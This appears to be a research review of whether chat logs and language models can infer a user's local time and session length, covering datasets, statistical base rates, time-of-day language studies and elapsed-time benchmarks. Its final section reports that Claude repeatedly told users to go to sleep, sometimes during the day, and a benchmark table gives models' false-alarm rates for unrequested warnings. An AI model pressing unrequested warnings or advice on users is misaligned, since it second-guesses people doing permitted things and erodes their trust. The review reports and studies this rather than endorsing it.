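The study would take chat logs with reliable timestamps, have people label the stated cues by hand, and compare each cue with the actual local hour and session length. Donated account exports are the best source. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) paid participants $5 each to donate their ChatGPT conversations, which include creation times.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) obtained full exports from 36 undergraduates and reports a mean session of 13.2 minutes. At most 5.5% of sessions can therefore have lasted four hours or more, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 13.2 minutes. Even if only 2% were that long, as assumed earlier, they would take up more than a third of the students' total session time, so 2% may be too high for this group.

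Large public logs are easier to get, but they may not show the user's local hour. WildChat collects conversations from a free ChatGPT site whose users agreed to have their chats recorded. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), WildChat's largest public release covers April 2023 to July 2025 and includes the time the server received each reply, to the second, and a scrambled version of the user's IP address.

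Server times are enough to measure the gaps between messages and the length of a sitting, because subtracting one time from another cancels out the time zone. Working out the user's time of day also requires their time zone, and knowing their country may not be enough to identify it. For example, when it is 03:00 Coordinated Universal Time in January, it is 10 p.m. the previous day in New York and 7 p.m. in Los Angeles.

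Researchers also couldn't work out a user's time zone from the remarks they want to test, because if they used "it's 3 a.m." to set the user's clock, the remark would always appear true. They would need to ask each donor where they were living and travelling, or get the time zone from the device. *High academic performance is associated with shorter sleep and later bedtimes* (2020) used participants' time zones to convert the times of VK posts to local hours before treating late posts as a sign of bedtime.

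The researchers would have to decide how long a break must last to end a sitting. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) starts a new ChatGPT session when more than an hour passes between a household's visits to the same conversation, and reports that other cut-offs change its session counts moderately. The researchers should also try several cut-offs, but they should measure breaks across all of a user's conversations combined.

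When a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new answer, ChatGPT exports store the result as a separate branch. Moore and colleagues kept only one branch of each conversation, which makes sense for studying what people wrote. If the same data were used to measure timing, though, an hour of rewriting could look like an hour away from the screen.

People who donate their chat logs may be unusually open. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated logs from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, with people who did not. The donors scored higher on self-disclosure, so their logs may overstate how often users mention sleep or the time, although donors could remove sensitive passages first. The paper is inconsistent about whether donors used the service more or less intensively than non-donors, which matters because heavy users are the most relevant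 group here.

With these problems dealt with as far as possible, the study could produce the following figures.

| Figure | How to calculate it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of stated cues | Share of users, sittings and messages with at least one cue of each kind | Shows how often there is anything to go on |
| Base rates | Share of messages sent at night; share of sittings over four hours | Gives the starting odds |
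| Likelihood ratio of a remark | Share of long sittings with the remark ÷ share of other sittings with it | Shows how far the remark should move an estimate |
| Accuracy of stated hours | Difference between the hour a user states and the local clock | Shows how literally to take "it's 3 a.m." |
| Rate of silence | Share of long sittings with no cue of any kind | Shows how many a text-only method must miss |

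The same calculation for night-time messages would give the likelihood ratios for time of day. Each figure should also be averaged by user, as Sehgal and colleagues did for their main comparisons, so that one person with 100,000 messages doesn't decide the result.

The people labelling the messages shouldn't know when they were sent, or they might read a vague "still up" as a late-night remark just because it was sent at 3 a.m. The sample should include extra night-time messages and long sittings, since there may otherwise be too few to study, and the results should then be weighted to reflect how common these are in the full data. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of ChatGPT and Grok conversations, activity is lowest between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. local time.

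The hardest part would be measuring remarks that are rare in ordinary sittings. If "talking all day" appears in 0.1% of sittings, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten examples, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. A sample of 100,000 would narrow that to between 0.08% and 0.12%, but it would be too large to read by hand.

A language model could do the first pass, but people would need to check what it finds. When Moore and colleagues tested their labelling model on 280 randomly chosen messages, it found a match in 49, and most of the human raters agreed in only 19 of those. People would also need to read a random sample of the sittings in which the model found nothing. If they read 3,000 and found no missed remarks, the true rate of misses could still be as high as 0.1%, the same size as the figure they were trying to measure. They would need to read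 about 30,000 to rule out a rate above 0.01%.

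## Can the hour be read from topic and style alone?

Nobody knows how many users ever mention the time. For those who don't, the only clues are the topic and style of their messages. Anthropic and Microsoft have both published hourly figures on the topics people bring to their chatbots. Neither company tried to guess the hour from a message, but Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate how accurate such guesses would be.

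### What people ask for at different hours

Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 groups requests to Claude into clusters of similar ones and compares each cluster's share of conversations in a given hour with its overall average. The hourly figures cover worldwide use of Claude's chat apps and of Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. and requests for news at 7 a.m. Business correspondence peaks slightly at 10–11 a.m. Recipe requests have one of the biggest spikes, at 6 p.m., when their share is 2.3 times its average.

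The report gives these hours as local time, though its main text doesn't explain how Anthropic established each user's time zone. It also doesn't give the size of the 5 a.m. peak in requests for sleep advice, which could be large or small. Some of those requests presumably include stated cues such as "I can't sleep", which are evidence of the hour beyond the topic itself.

In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts. Automated classifiers gave each conversation one of 29 topics, or none if the subject was unclear. In a blog post of the same name, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) add that the system works from a summary of each conversation.

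On desktop computers, work and careers was the top topic from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., ahead of technology. Religion and philosophy ranked higher overnight, until dawn. On phones, health came first at every hour.

Each conversation came with a country, a date and a time, but the paper's data description doesn't mention converting times to the user's local time. Microsoft probably converted them in some way, because work topics would be unlikely to match office hours if times for users around the world were all recorded in one time zone.

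The bigger difficulty is that Costa-Gomes and colleagues report ranks, and a topic can rise in rank while its share of conversations falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that travel makes up 3.2% of conversations by day, food 3.1% and religion 3.0%, and that overnight the shares are 2.4%, 2.5% and 2.9%. Religion rises from third to first, but because its share falls, a question about God would be slight evidence that it was daytime. Religion's real share may well rise at night, but we can't tell from its rank.

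The night-time pattern also varied from month to month. Religion and philosophy entered the top ten on phones in June 2025 but not in July.

### How far a recipe narrows down the hour

Anthropic's recipe figure is more useful, because it compares shares. Bayes' rule turns it into a probability:

chance of the hour, given the topic = the hour's share of all conversations × (the topic's frequency in that hour ÷ its average frequency)

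If traffic were even across the day, the hour starting at 6 p.m. would have 1/24 of all conversations, or about 4.2%. Its share of recipe requests would be 2.3 times as large, or about 9.6%. Guessing "6 p.m." for every recipe request would therefore be wrong about nine times in ten.

Guessing a wider window improves accuracy only a little. Even if recipe requests were 2.3 times as common as their daily average throughout 5 to 8 p.m., only about 29% of them would fall in that window. A topic would have to be more than 12 times as common in a single hour as on average for a message about it to be more likely than not to come from that hour.

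Traffic is uneven, though, which matters most at night. If about 11% of conversations fall between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., as in Sehgal and colleagues' ChatGPT data, each of those six hours averages 1.8% of conversations and each of the other 18 averages 4.9%. The table shows the effect of a spike as large as the recipe one on an average night-time hour and on an average hour from the rest of the day.

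| Hour in which the topic spikes | Share of all conversations | Chance of that hour, given the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Any hour, if traffic were even | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| Average hour between 5 a.m. and 11 p.m. | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| Average hour between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 1.8% | 4.2% |

If a topic spiked at night as sharply as recipes do at 6 p.m., a message on that topic would have about a 4% chance of having been sent in the peak hour. For a message to be more likely than not to come from an average night-time hour, its topic would have to be about 27 times as common in that hour as it is overall.

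The hour when a topic peaks may not even be the most likely hour for a message about it. If requests for sleep advice made up three times their average share of conversations at 5 a.m., when 1.8% of conversations take place, and 1.2 times their average share at 10 p.m., when 6% do, then about 5% of the requests would come at 5 a.m. and about 7% at 10 p.m. The peak as Anthropic defines it would still be 5 a.m., because sleep makes up a larger share of the conversations at that hour.

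Topic also varies with the day of the week, which makes the hour harder to infer. Anthropic reports that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A user chatting about films could be doing so on a Tuesday evening or a Saturday morning.

### Guessing the hour from a whole passage

A single topic is weak evidence of the hour, but a passage may contain several clues that suggest the same hour. The nearest thing to a direct test is *What time is it?* (Kim, Pethe and Skiena, 2020), which searched 52,183 works of fiction for phrases that name an hour, such as "two o'clock". The researchers hid each phrase and trained models to guess the hour from the surrounding sentences.

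The best model, built on the language model BERT, was off by 2.27 hours on average. Random guesses would be off by six hours on average, since the largest possible error on a 24-hour clock is twelve. Words went with the hours a reader would expect, such as "breakfast" with 6 to 8 a.m., "lunch" with the hours around noon, and "moon" with 11 p.m. to 1 a.m.

Two people read *The Great Gatsby* and estimated the time at every paragraph, and their estimates differed by 1.85 hours on average. The model's guesses for the same book were 2.62 hours away from whichever reader's estimate was closer.

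A model with an error of two or three hours could often still tell the middle of the night from the middle of the afternoon. But some of the answers Kim and colleagues scored against may be wrong by twelve hours. Novelists rarely write "a.m." or "p.m.", so a separate model had to choose between them, and it agreed with human annotators only 76% of the time. The smallest error for any hour, 1.05 hours at 1 a.m., is also suspect because scanning software had misread many instances of "I am" as "1 am", and the model may have learned to recognise those.

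The hour is also much easier to infer from novels than from chats. Novelists set scenes with lamps, supper and people coming home, and these passages come from places where the author thought the hour worth mentioning. A user asking for a spreadsheet formula describes no scene. The error would probably be much larger for chatbot messages, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

### Does a person write differently at different hours?

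Style might help where topic doesn't, if the same person writes differently in the morning and at night. In *Exploring Language in Different Daily Time Segments*, Roland and King (2025) looked for such a difference in the posts and comments of 163 Reddit users. They divided the day into eight three-hour segments and tested how well GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could predict each post.

They placed other text in front of the post and checked which kind helped most, without telling the model the time or retraining it. The added text was the same length in every condition that had any, so that no condition could do better just because it had more words.

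| Text placed before the post | Perplexity | Next word guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198.21 | 25% |
| Posts by other people | 180.61 | 27% |
| Same author, other times of day | 160.31 | 29% |
| Same author, same time of day | 129.14 | 30% |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between at each step, so lower is better. Text from the same time of day cut perplexity by about a fifth compared with the same author's other writing, but raised the share of correct guesses by only one percentage point. In a segment-by-segment comparison, same-time text gave lower perplexity in 58% of cases and higher perplexity in 38%.

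The model may have done better because the added text was about the same subject, which is a simpler explanation than a change of style. People often post several comments in one discussion within an hour or two, and those comments fall in the same three-hour segment. Roland and King allowed text from other days but don't describe leaving out text from the same day, which would be the obvious way to check.

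The researchers also didn't know where the writers lived, so they converted every time to their own time zone in Atlantic Canada. The same segment of the day could have been morning for one writer and night for another. The experiment can therefore show that a person's writing varies over the day, but not what night-time writing looks like.

If knowing the time of day makes someone's words easier to predict, their words are also some evidence about the time of day. But using that evidence would require a collection of the person's earlier messages with the times attached, and a company that has those almost certainly knows when the new message was sent too.

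### Patterns in millions of posts

A guess made without a record of the individual has to rely on how people in general write at different hours. *Diurnal variations of psychometric indicators in Twitter content* (Dzogang, Lightman and Cristianini, 2018) counted words in 800 million tweets from 54 British cities, using 73 lists of words that psychologists associate with particular emotions, concerns and styles. How often people used the words in each list followed a daily cycle.

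Language associated with analytical thinking, which uses many articles and prepositions, was most common between 6 and 10 a.m. A sample of tweets from those hours contained many updates, news stories and links. Words about death and religion peaked between 3 and 5 a.m., when positive emotion was low. Religion and philosophy also rise overnight as topics on Copilot, although the tweets are several years older and come from one country.

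Dzogang and colleagues describe these changes as dramatic, but their method makes it hard to know how large they are. Before averaging, they rescaled each word's frequency so that every word had the same amount of variation within each day. This stops a few very common words from dominating a list, but it also means a word whose use barely changes can produce as pronounced a curve as one whose use doubles.

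A smaller study gives a better idea of the size. *Empath* (2016), which introduces a tool for measuring topics and emotions in text, examined 591,520 tweets from the US Pacific time zone. Negative wording was lowest around 8 a.m. and highest around 11 p.m. A test for differences between the 24 hours gave an F value of 17.2, with 23 and 591,520 degrees of freedom, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The same numbers show how much of the variation between single tweets goes with the hour:

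(23 × 17.2) ÷ (23 × 17.2 + 591,520) ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

The other 99.93% is unrelated to the average difference between hours. With over half a million tweets, a researcher can be confident that people are gloomier at 11 p.m. than at 8 a.m., but a single gloomy tweet is almost no help in working out the hour.

A chatbot with only one user's message can't detect some patterns even in principle, because they appear only when many messages are compared. Truong, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Circadian Modulation of Semantic Exploration in Social Media Language*, measured how different Reddit posts were from others written in the same hour, using 2.9 million posts from four countries. The differences were greatest at about 3 a.m. in the United States and Canada, 4 a.m. in Britain and 5 a.m. in India.

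Even the group pattern may be partly due to there being fewer posts at night. Truong and colleagues scored each post by its distance from the tenth most similar post in its hour. That distance tends to be larger when there are fewer posts, even if nobody is writing differently, and the researchers don't mention comparing equal numbers of posts in their methods section.

### The same people, or different ones?

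An average can also change over the day without any individual changing, because different people are awake at different hours. Dzogang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from changes within individuals, since they collected the tweets without identifying the writers.

The mix of people probably does change with the hour. *Depression alters the circadian pattern of online activity* found that Twitter users with depression were active at different hours from a random group and used far more words linked to self-reflection and rumination. Among Sehgal and colleagues' ChatGPT users, those with more symptoms of depression did more of their chatting at night.

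Suppose one group of users writes in a brooding style in 10% of its messages and another in 5%, at every hour of the day. Suppose also that both groups send the same number of messages, with the first sending 14.2% of its messages at night and the second 9.7%, the night-time shares from that study. Brooding messages would then make up about 8.0% of night-time messages and 7.4% of daytime ones, even though neither group's style changes with the hour.

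A brooding message from a stranger would be very slight evidence that it is night, and it would be no evidence if the writer is already known to brood just as often at noon. Treating brooding as a sign of the hour would regularly make people with depression appear to be up late.

### Writing after a night without sleep

A night without sleep had no clear effect on how many words people could list in one experiment, although lost sleep might still be easier to detect in language than the hour is. Holding, Sundelin and colleagues (2019), in *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks*, randomly assigned 183 healthy adults to stay awake for a night or sleep normally. The next day, each participant had a minute per letter to name as many words as possible beginning with F, A and S. The sleep-deprived group averaged 41 words and the rested group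 38, a difference that could easily be chance.

Sleep loss had no clear effect on how well participants described words to a partner, or on how long or loudly they spoke. But in a task with nine toy bricks, pairs placed about 1.2 fewer bricks correctly when the person following instructions to build the model had not slept. A tired chatbot user may therefore be more likely to misread a reply than to write an odd message. However, all these tasks were spoken, and most lasted only a few minutes.

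Holding and colleagues note that some earlier experiments, in groups of 9 to 24 people, did find poorer word-finding after sleep loss. Others reported slurred, slower or more monotonous speech. Typing removes most of those signs, though it might preserve slowness. *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (2017) timed the keystrokes of search engine users and found that they typed slowest at habitual sleep times, such as 4 a.m. But the finished message doesn't show how fast the user typed it, and an app that timed the keystrokes would already have access to the device's clock.

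### Night workers and second-language writers

A nurse who comes home from a night shift at 7 a.m. may want a recipe for dinner and then something to watch before bed. A chatbot that relied on the usual daily pattern would take both requests as signs of evening. More clues of this kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because the nurse's whole routine has shifted and they would also suggest evening.

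Daily patterns in writing might be more useful for inferring the hour if they came from people's body clocks rather than from mealtimes and office hours. In *Diurnal patterns in Twitter sentiment in Italy and United Kingdom are correlated*, Wang, Lightman and Cristianini (2024) compared emotional wording in the two countries during the 2020 lockdowns, when many ordinary routines had stopped. The daily patterns still matched, which supports a biological cause, though the researchers can't rule out other daily signals common to both countries. Even a biological rhythm would identify the nurse's local hour only if night work hadn't changed that rhythm.

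People writing in a second language raise a different problem, because the studies of style draw mostly on English. Truong and colleagues kept only English posts, and Roland and King removed posts that mixed languages. In the British tweets, articles were more common in the morning. Russian has no articles, so a Russian speaker may leave out "the" and "a" in English at any time of day. A program trained on those tweets could mistake that user's morning messages for late-night ones.

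## How reliably do language models work out how much time has passed?

No one seems to have published a direct test of how well language models infer time from what users write. Such a test would give a model real users' messages without their timestamps, ask what time it was for the user or how long the session had lasted, and compare the answers with the actual times. Researchers have instead tested parts of this ability, mostly using conversations they wrote themselves or questions about another kind of time, such as how long a model took to write a reply.

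The missing test would also need a baseline. If only 2% of sittings last more than four hours, as in the earlier worked example, a model that always answers "less than four hours" is right 98% of the time, even if it ignores the messages. The test should also let the model answer that it can't tell, because many messages contain no clues about how much time has passed.

### Transcript length as a clock

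When a conversation has no timestamps and the user never mentions the time, a model still has one piece of evidence about elapsed time, which is how much text there is. Models process text in units called tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose that models treat tokens as units of time. They express the link between the two as a simple relation:

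time = number of tokens × seconds per token

Token counts give a fairly good estimate of how long a model's own replies took, because a given model on given hardware generates text at a roughly steady speed. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 300-token reply takes six seconds.

Estimating elapsed time from token counts fails for the user's messages, because the model can't observe how fast the user writes. Wang and colleagues contrast a user who types a few words slowly while thinking with one who pastes in a long passage. To use invented numbers, a 20-token message that took five minutes to write averages 15 seconds per token, while a 2,000-token passage pasted in four seconds averages 0.002, which is 7,500 times faster. Pauses are even harder to estimate, because a user who leaves to cook dinner produces no tokens.

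Suppose a conversation contains 50 messages from the user and 50 replies, each of which took the model six seconds, or five minutes in total. The user could have sent all 50 messages between 8 and 10 p.m. on Monday. They could also have sent ten a night from Monday to Friday, spending about 24 minutes each night, with just over four days between the first message and the last. A model that estimates elapsed time by counting tokens or messages has to give the same answer in both cases. If it assumes that a long transcript means a long day, it may also get the time of day wrong, which is one possible reason why Claude has told people to go to bed in the daytime.

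Wang and colleagues asked six language models which of two chatbot replies had taken longer to generate. They used 300 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each with two replies of very different lengths. In the versions without timestamps, they told the models that the same system had generated both replies at a constant speed, so the longer reply was the right answer. In other versions they added timestamps, some of which showed the longer reply taking less time.

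| What the model received with the two replies | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No time cues | 67% | 92% |
| Token counts | 93% | 100% |
| Timestamps that matched the lengths | 77% | 99% |
| Misleading timestamps | 27% | 99% |
| Misleading timestamps and correct token counts | 13% | 99% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the 13% in the last row reflects a consistent choice. Wang and colleagues appear to have counted answers that matched the timestamps as correct. If so, the lowest-scoring model, Qwen-2.5-7B, nearly always relied on the length of the text, even though the timestamps contradicted it. The two models trained to reason at length before answering scored 94% and 99% in that row, while the other four scored between 13% and 49%.

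The token counts were accurate, but they led some models to rely less on the better evidence. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 83% with misleading timestamps alone and 49% when it also had the counts.

These results concern how long a model spent writing, usually seconds or minutes, not how many hours a user spent chatting. The six models are also old, and Wang and colleagues tested no commercial ones such as GPT or Claude. Longer conversations probably take longer on average, so length may be some evidence of how much time has passed for the user, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

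In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether models respond to a user in a hurry. They put 2,017 questions to the same models with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." Answers to the hurried versions were shorter by an average of 5.5% to 10.6%, depending on the set of questions, and accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets. The models were reacting to a stated cue about time and didn't have to estimate anything. They may have read "quickly" as a request for a short answer, a connection the paper also discusses.

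### Noticing a gap between messages

Gaps in a conversation are a separate problem, because even a perfect estimate of reading and typing speed would not reveal that a user had gone away for a week. GapChat, a 2023 dataset by Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao, was an early attempt to deal with them. It contains conversations that break off and resume after different lengths of time. In work of this kind, the model is told how long the user has been away and only has to respond sensibly.

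Cheng and colleagues tested whether models behave as though time has passed. Their dataset, TicToc, has 76 scenarios in which an assistant looks something up or carries out a task, and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. Some facts, such as share prices, change within seconds or minutes, while others, such as published regulations, hardly change. The model has to decide whether to use its tool again or answer from the information it already has.

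Cheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate the test conversations from examples they had written, and 1,864 remained after filtering. Each came in three versions, with a small, medium or large time gap before the final question. At least five people judged each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions in which the judges clearly preferred one course of action and excluded the other 46% as unclear.

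The score, called the normalised alignment rate, is an average of two percentages:

score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases in which the model looks again + share of "answer directly" cases in which it answers directly)

A model that always looks again gets 100% on the cases where people would look again and 0% on the cases where they wouldn't, for a score of 50%. A model that never looks again also scores 50%, as does one that decides by tossing a coin. A model that looks again in 70% of the cases where people would, and in 40% of the cases where they wouldn't, scores ½ × (70% + 60%) = 65%.

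None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best score was just above 55%, which is unsurprising because the three versions of each conversation were then identical.

With timestamps, most models looked things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. Difficulty with subtraction doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low scores, because stating the length of the gap outright brought little improvement. Many models may not have used the times at all. Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of the traces.

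Models also used their tools more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns to roughly estimate how old information is. If so, this is the same shortcut as counting tokens, and it fails for the same reason.

A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Further training with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, worked much better. The researchers report very large gains on scenarios held back from training for all the models they trained, though none had more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

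Training can therefore fix poor use of timestamps, at least in small models and on conversations built in the same way. It can't help a model detect a gap that left no trace in the text. The TicToc models were also from 2025 or earlier.

### Training with time tags and silent turns

In *TIME*, Das (2026) trained models on conversations in which users' messages carried a tag with the date and time. The conversations also included "ticks", turns containing only a time tag, to show that time had passed without the user writing anything.

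In one of his examples, a user studies late into the night and then goes quiet. A tick arrives at 8:35 in the morning. The model infers that the user may have fallen asleep, writes "Good morning!" and offers more help. That is a sensible reading, but the tick shows only how long the silence lasted, so the user might equally have stayed up all night studying.

Das trained four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on synthetic conversations in three stages and then on 128 highly varied ones in a final stage. He tested them on TIMEBench, his own set of 77 short dialogues with timestamps. Each model answered every dialogue ten times. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer met a stated goal, such as noticing an impossible date or recognising that a plan was out of date.

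| Model size (billions of parameters) | Before training, without written reasoning | Before training, with written reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.5 | 30.1 | 52.6 |
| 8 | 21.6 | 33.0 | 59.9 |
| 14 | 29.5 | 34.4 | 64.8 |
| 32 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 64.8 |

After training, the smallest model scored higher than the largest had before training. Part of the gain could come from familiarity with the tags, which the models had not seen in this form before. But most of the 32-billion-parameter model's improvement came after the first stage, which mainly taught the format. Das reports that this stage raised the model's score from 37.4 to 42.5, and that the second, which introduced gaps and ticks, raised it to 56.9. The score then fell to 52.1 before the final stage raised it to 64.8.

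These numbers warrant caution because Das worked alone, developed the test alongside the training method, and tried only one family of models. He also used a single judging model, which he says made occasional mistakes in both directions.

Most of TIMEBench also tests the reverse of inferring time from what users write. The model is given the time and has to work out the user's situation, for example that someone returning after a long gap may have moved on. Only one of the seven categories, with 11 dialogues, comes close to testing whether models can infer time. In it, the model has to reconstruct a timeline from evidence scattered through the conversation, but the users' turns still carry timestamps.

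### Models' own running time, and deadlines

Models are also bad at estimating how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 tasks and asked for an estimate in seconds before each one. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Estimates made afterwards were also wrong. GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and in longer jobs with tools it was "30 seconds" for runs of ten minutes.

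Garikaparthi argues that models have information about how long such tasks take people but not about their own speed. This missing information matters more as agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, take on jobs lasting hours. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time in runs that long. A conversation with an agent that runs all afternoon can last five hours, with the user present for ten minutes.

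*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models can act on a deadline during a conversation by having pairs of them negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. When both sides were told the time limit only at the start, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations, compared with 32% when every message included the number of seconds left. With a limit on turns instead of time, it reached a deal in at least 98% of negotiations, so it was clearly able to bargain.

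The negotiators could have estimated much of the elapsed time themselves. They were told that messages used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, so 600 words took four minutes. This gave the model the speed it needed to convert tokens into time, but it still let nearly every deadline pass.

But failing to track time may be only part of the explanation. A vague reminder with every message that the deadline was approaching led to more deals than the exact countdown did. This suggests that the model could have the correct time remaining and still not change its behaviour.

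In May 2026 Sehgal and colleagues also tried telling models to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move, with mixed results.

| Model | Time limit stated once | Told to track the time | Given the seconds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Telling a chatbot to keep track of time would therefore be an unreliable fix too, and its operator would need to test the instruction on each model. But the negotiation results don't apply to estimates of a user's time, because no user was typing and the pace of the conversation was mostly fixed in advance.

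### What the newest models do with the time

*Before You Continue* comes closest to a direct test. It covers 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, both from July 2026. In one conversation, a user is due at the dentist at 11:30 to have a tooth removed under sedation, and the chatbot has explained that they must stop drinking, even water, two hours beforehand. At 10:05 the user asks whether it is better to gulp or sip a bottle of water. The cutoff had passed 35 minutes earlier, but Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggested steady sips.

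The researchers measured two abilities. In some conversations, they replaced the last message with a direct question about how much time had passed or remained, and accepted answers within two minutes or 5% of the true figure, whichever was larger. In others, they kept the ordinary request and checked whether the model noticed that the user was about to break a rule or had already broken it. They also included requests that broke no rule, to identify models that warn everyone.

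| Model | Durations right when asked | Broken rules caught unasked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 47.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0% | 47.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | 8.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 13 models | 92.4% | 30.5% | 2.0% |

Recent large models can calculate elapsed time when they have the times and are asked to, but they are much worse at noticing that the answer matters. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, models that had calculated the duration correctly still failed to notice that a rule had been broken 62% of the time. Putting the elapsed time in the system prompt fixed only about half of those misses.

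The 30.5% comes from conversations the researchers selected to separate better models from worse ones. These are probably harder than ordinary chats, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often chatbots fail in everyday use. Other models did the scoring, and a human who checked a sample of the main set agreed with them only moderately. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 caught far more broken rules than any other, but it also raised more false alarms.

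Su and colleagues found a similar split over much longer gaps, in conversations about appointments whose dates had passed. Of the 92 usable answers in which the model had checked the clock, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 answers, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 21. The successor's result is encouraging, but it comes from few answers and one kind of task.

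Models were no less likely to mistake a past appointment for an upcoming one after a longer absence. When Su and colleagues put the clock reading directly into the conversation, models made this mistake in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120 days. One explanation the researchers offer is that the models took "tonight" in an old note about resting to mean the evening of the user's return.

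Telling the models that the date had passed removed this error but may have led them to assume that the user had gone. In 102 of 189 answers, the model used wording associated with a completed event, although nothing in the conversation established whether the user had gone. The automatic check also counted hedged wording, so some of these answers were probably fine.

### Reading elapsed time from a user's words

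In some conversations, *Before You Continue* replaced the timestamps with a remark that implied how much time had passed, such as "Slept the night through, had breakfast". On 39 matched pairs, models caught 46.9% of broken rules with timestamps and 41.4% with the remark, so they must often have worked out roughly how long it had been from the user's words alone.

This is the best evidence so far that current models can use such remarks, but it comes from only 39 pairs, so the difference between the two rates could easily be larger or smaller in another sample. The remarks written for the test are also probably clearer than those of real users. The cues described the user's actual situation, so the comparison doesn't cover role-play or fiction.

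No one scored the models' estimates of elapsed time. The researchers had planned to ask how much time had passed in conversations with verbal cues, but they dropped all 138 of these items because the question had replaced the message containing the cue. A model can also catch a broken rule with a very rough estimate. If a sealant needs 48 hours to cure and the user has slept once since applying it, estimates of 9 and 14 hours both lead to the conclusion that it needs more time.

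In another comparison, the system prompt gave the current time and the opening message gave the time of the original event, so models had enough information to work out the elapsed time. They caught only 18.6% of broken rules, against 36.1% when every message had a timestamp. The 18.6% can't be compared directly with the 41.4% for verbal cues, because the two comparisons used different conversations. But both included a test with timestamps, and replacing these with a remark in the latest message lowered the detection rate much less than replacing them with a clock reading elsewhere in the text.

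The position of the evidence may explain this. A remark like "slept the night through" is in the message the model is answering, while a time in the system prompt could be thousands of words away. If so, a user's remark about the time would be most useful in the next reply and less useful twenty messages later. The researchers didn't test remarks at different distances, but they found that adding eight exchanges of small talk between a rule and the request that broke it reduced the share of broken rules caught from 19.2% to 12.9%, with the elapsed time unchanged.

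Users can also be wrong about how long it has been. In three of the 33 separate scenarios, the user claimed that a waiting period was over when timestamps available to the model showed that it wasn't. Models caught the broken rule in 36% of replies to these scenarios, about the same as in the whole set. Three scenarios are too few to say whether a false claim makes models less careful.

A model can ask the user about timing when the conversation contains no evidence of it. *Before You Continue* included 275 requests where the answer depended on how much time had passed and nothing in the text revealed it. The models asked about timing in 3.7% of their replies. Claude Opus 5 asked most often, in 16.7% of its replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in 1.5%, although it had got every duration right when it had timestamps.

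## Why did Claude tell people to go to bed in the daytime?

Researchers found most of these weaknesses in tests they built themselves, but a related one appeared in everyday chats. In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude kept telling them to go to bed, sometimes in the morning.

PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) says the habit had begun by March and affected models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Glitchwire's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep* quotes a complaint from early April and a user on X who said it was "never a thing before 4.6". Anthropic's first 4.6 models came out in February.

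On 11 May, according to mobilenet.cz's *AI model Claude, vás hlídá, abyste dost spali, pili a tak dále*, another X user posted that "hundreds and hundreds" of people on Reddit were describing the same thing. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, replied that the habit was a "Bit of a character tic" and that Anthropic knew about it and hoped to fix it in future models (Exame, 2026). In a follow-up, he said that Claude sometimes told him to sleep during the day, and that he found the advice "Very useful when right though", if too "coddling" at times (IBM, 2026).

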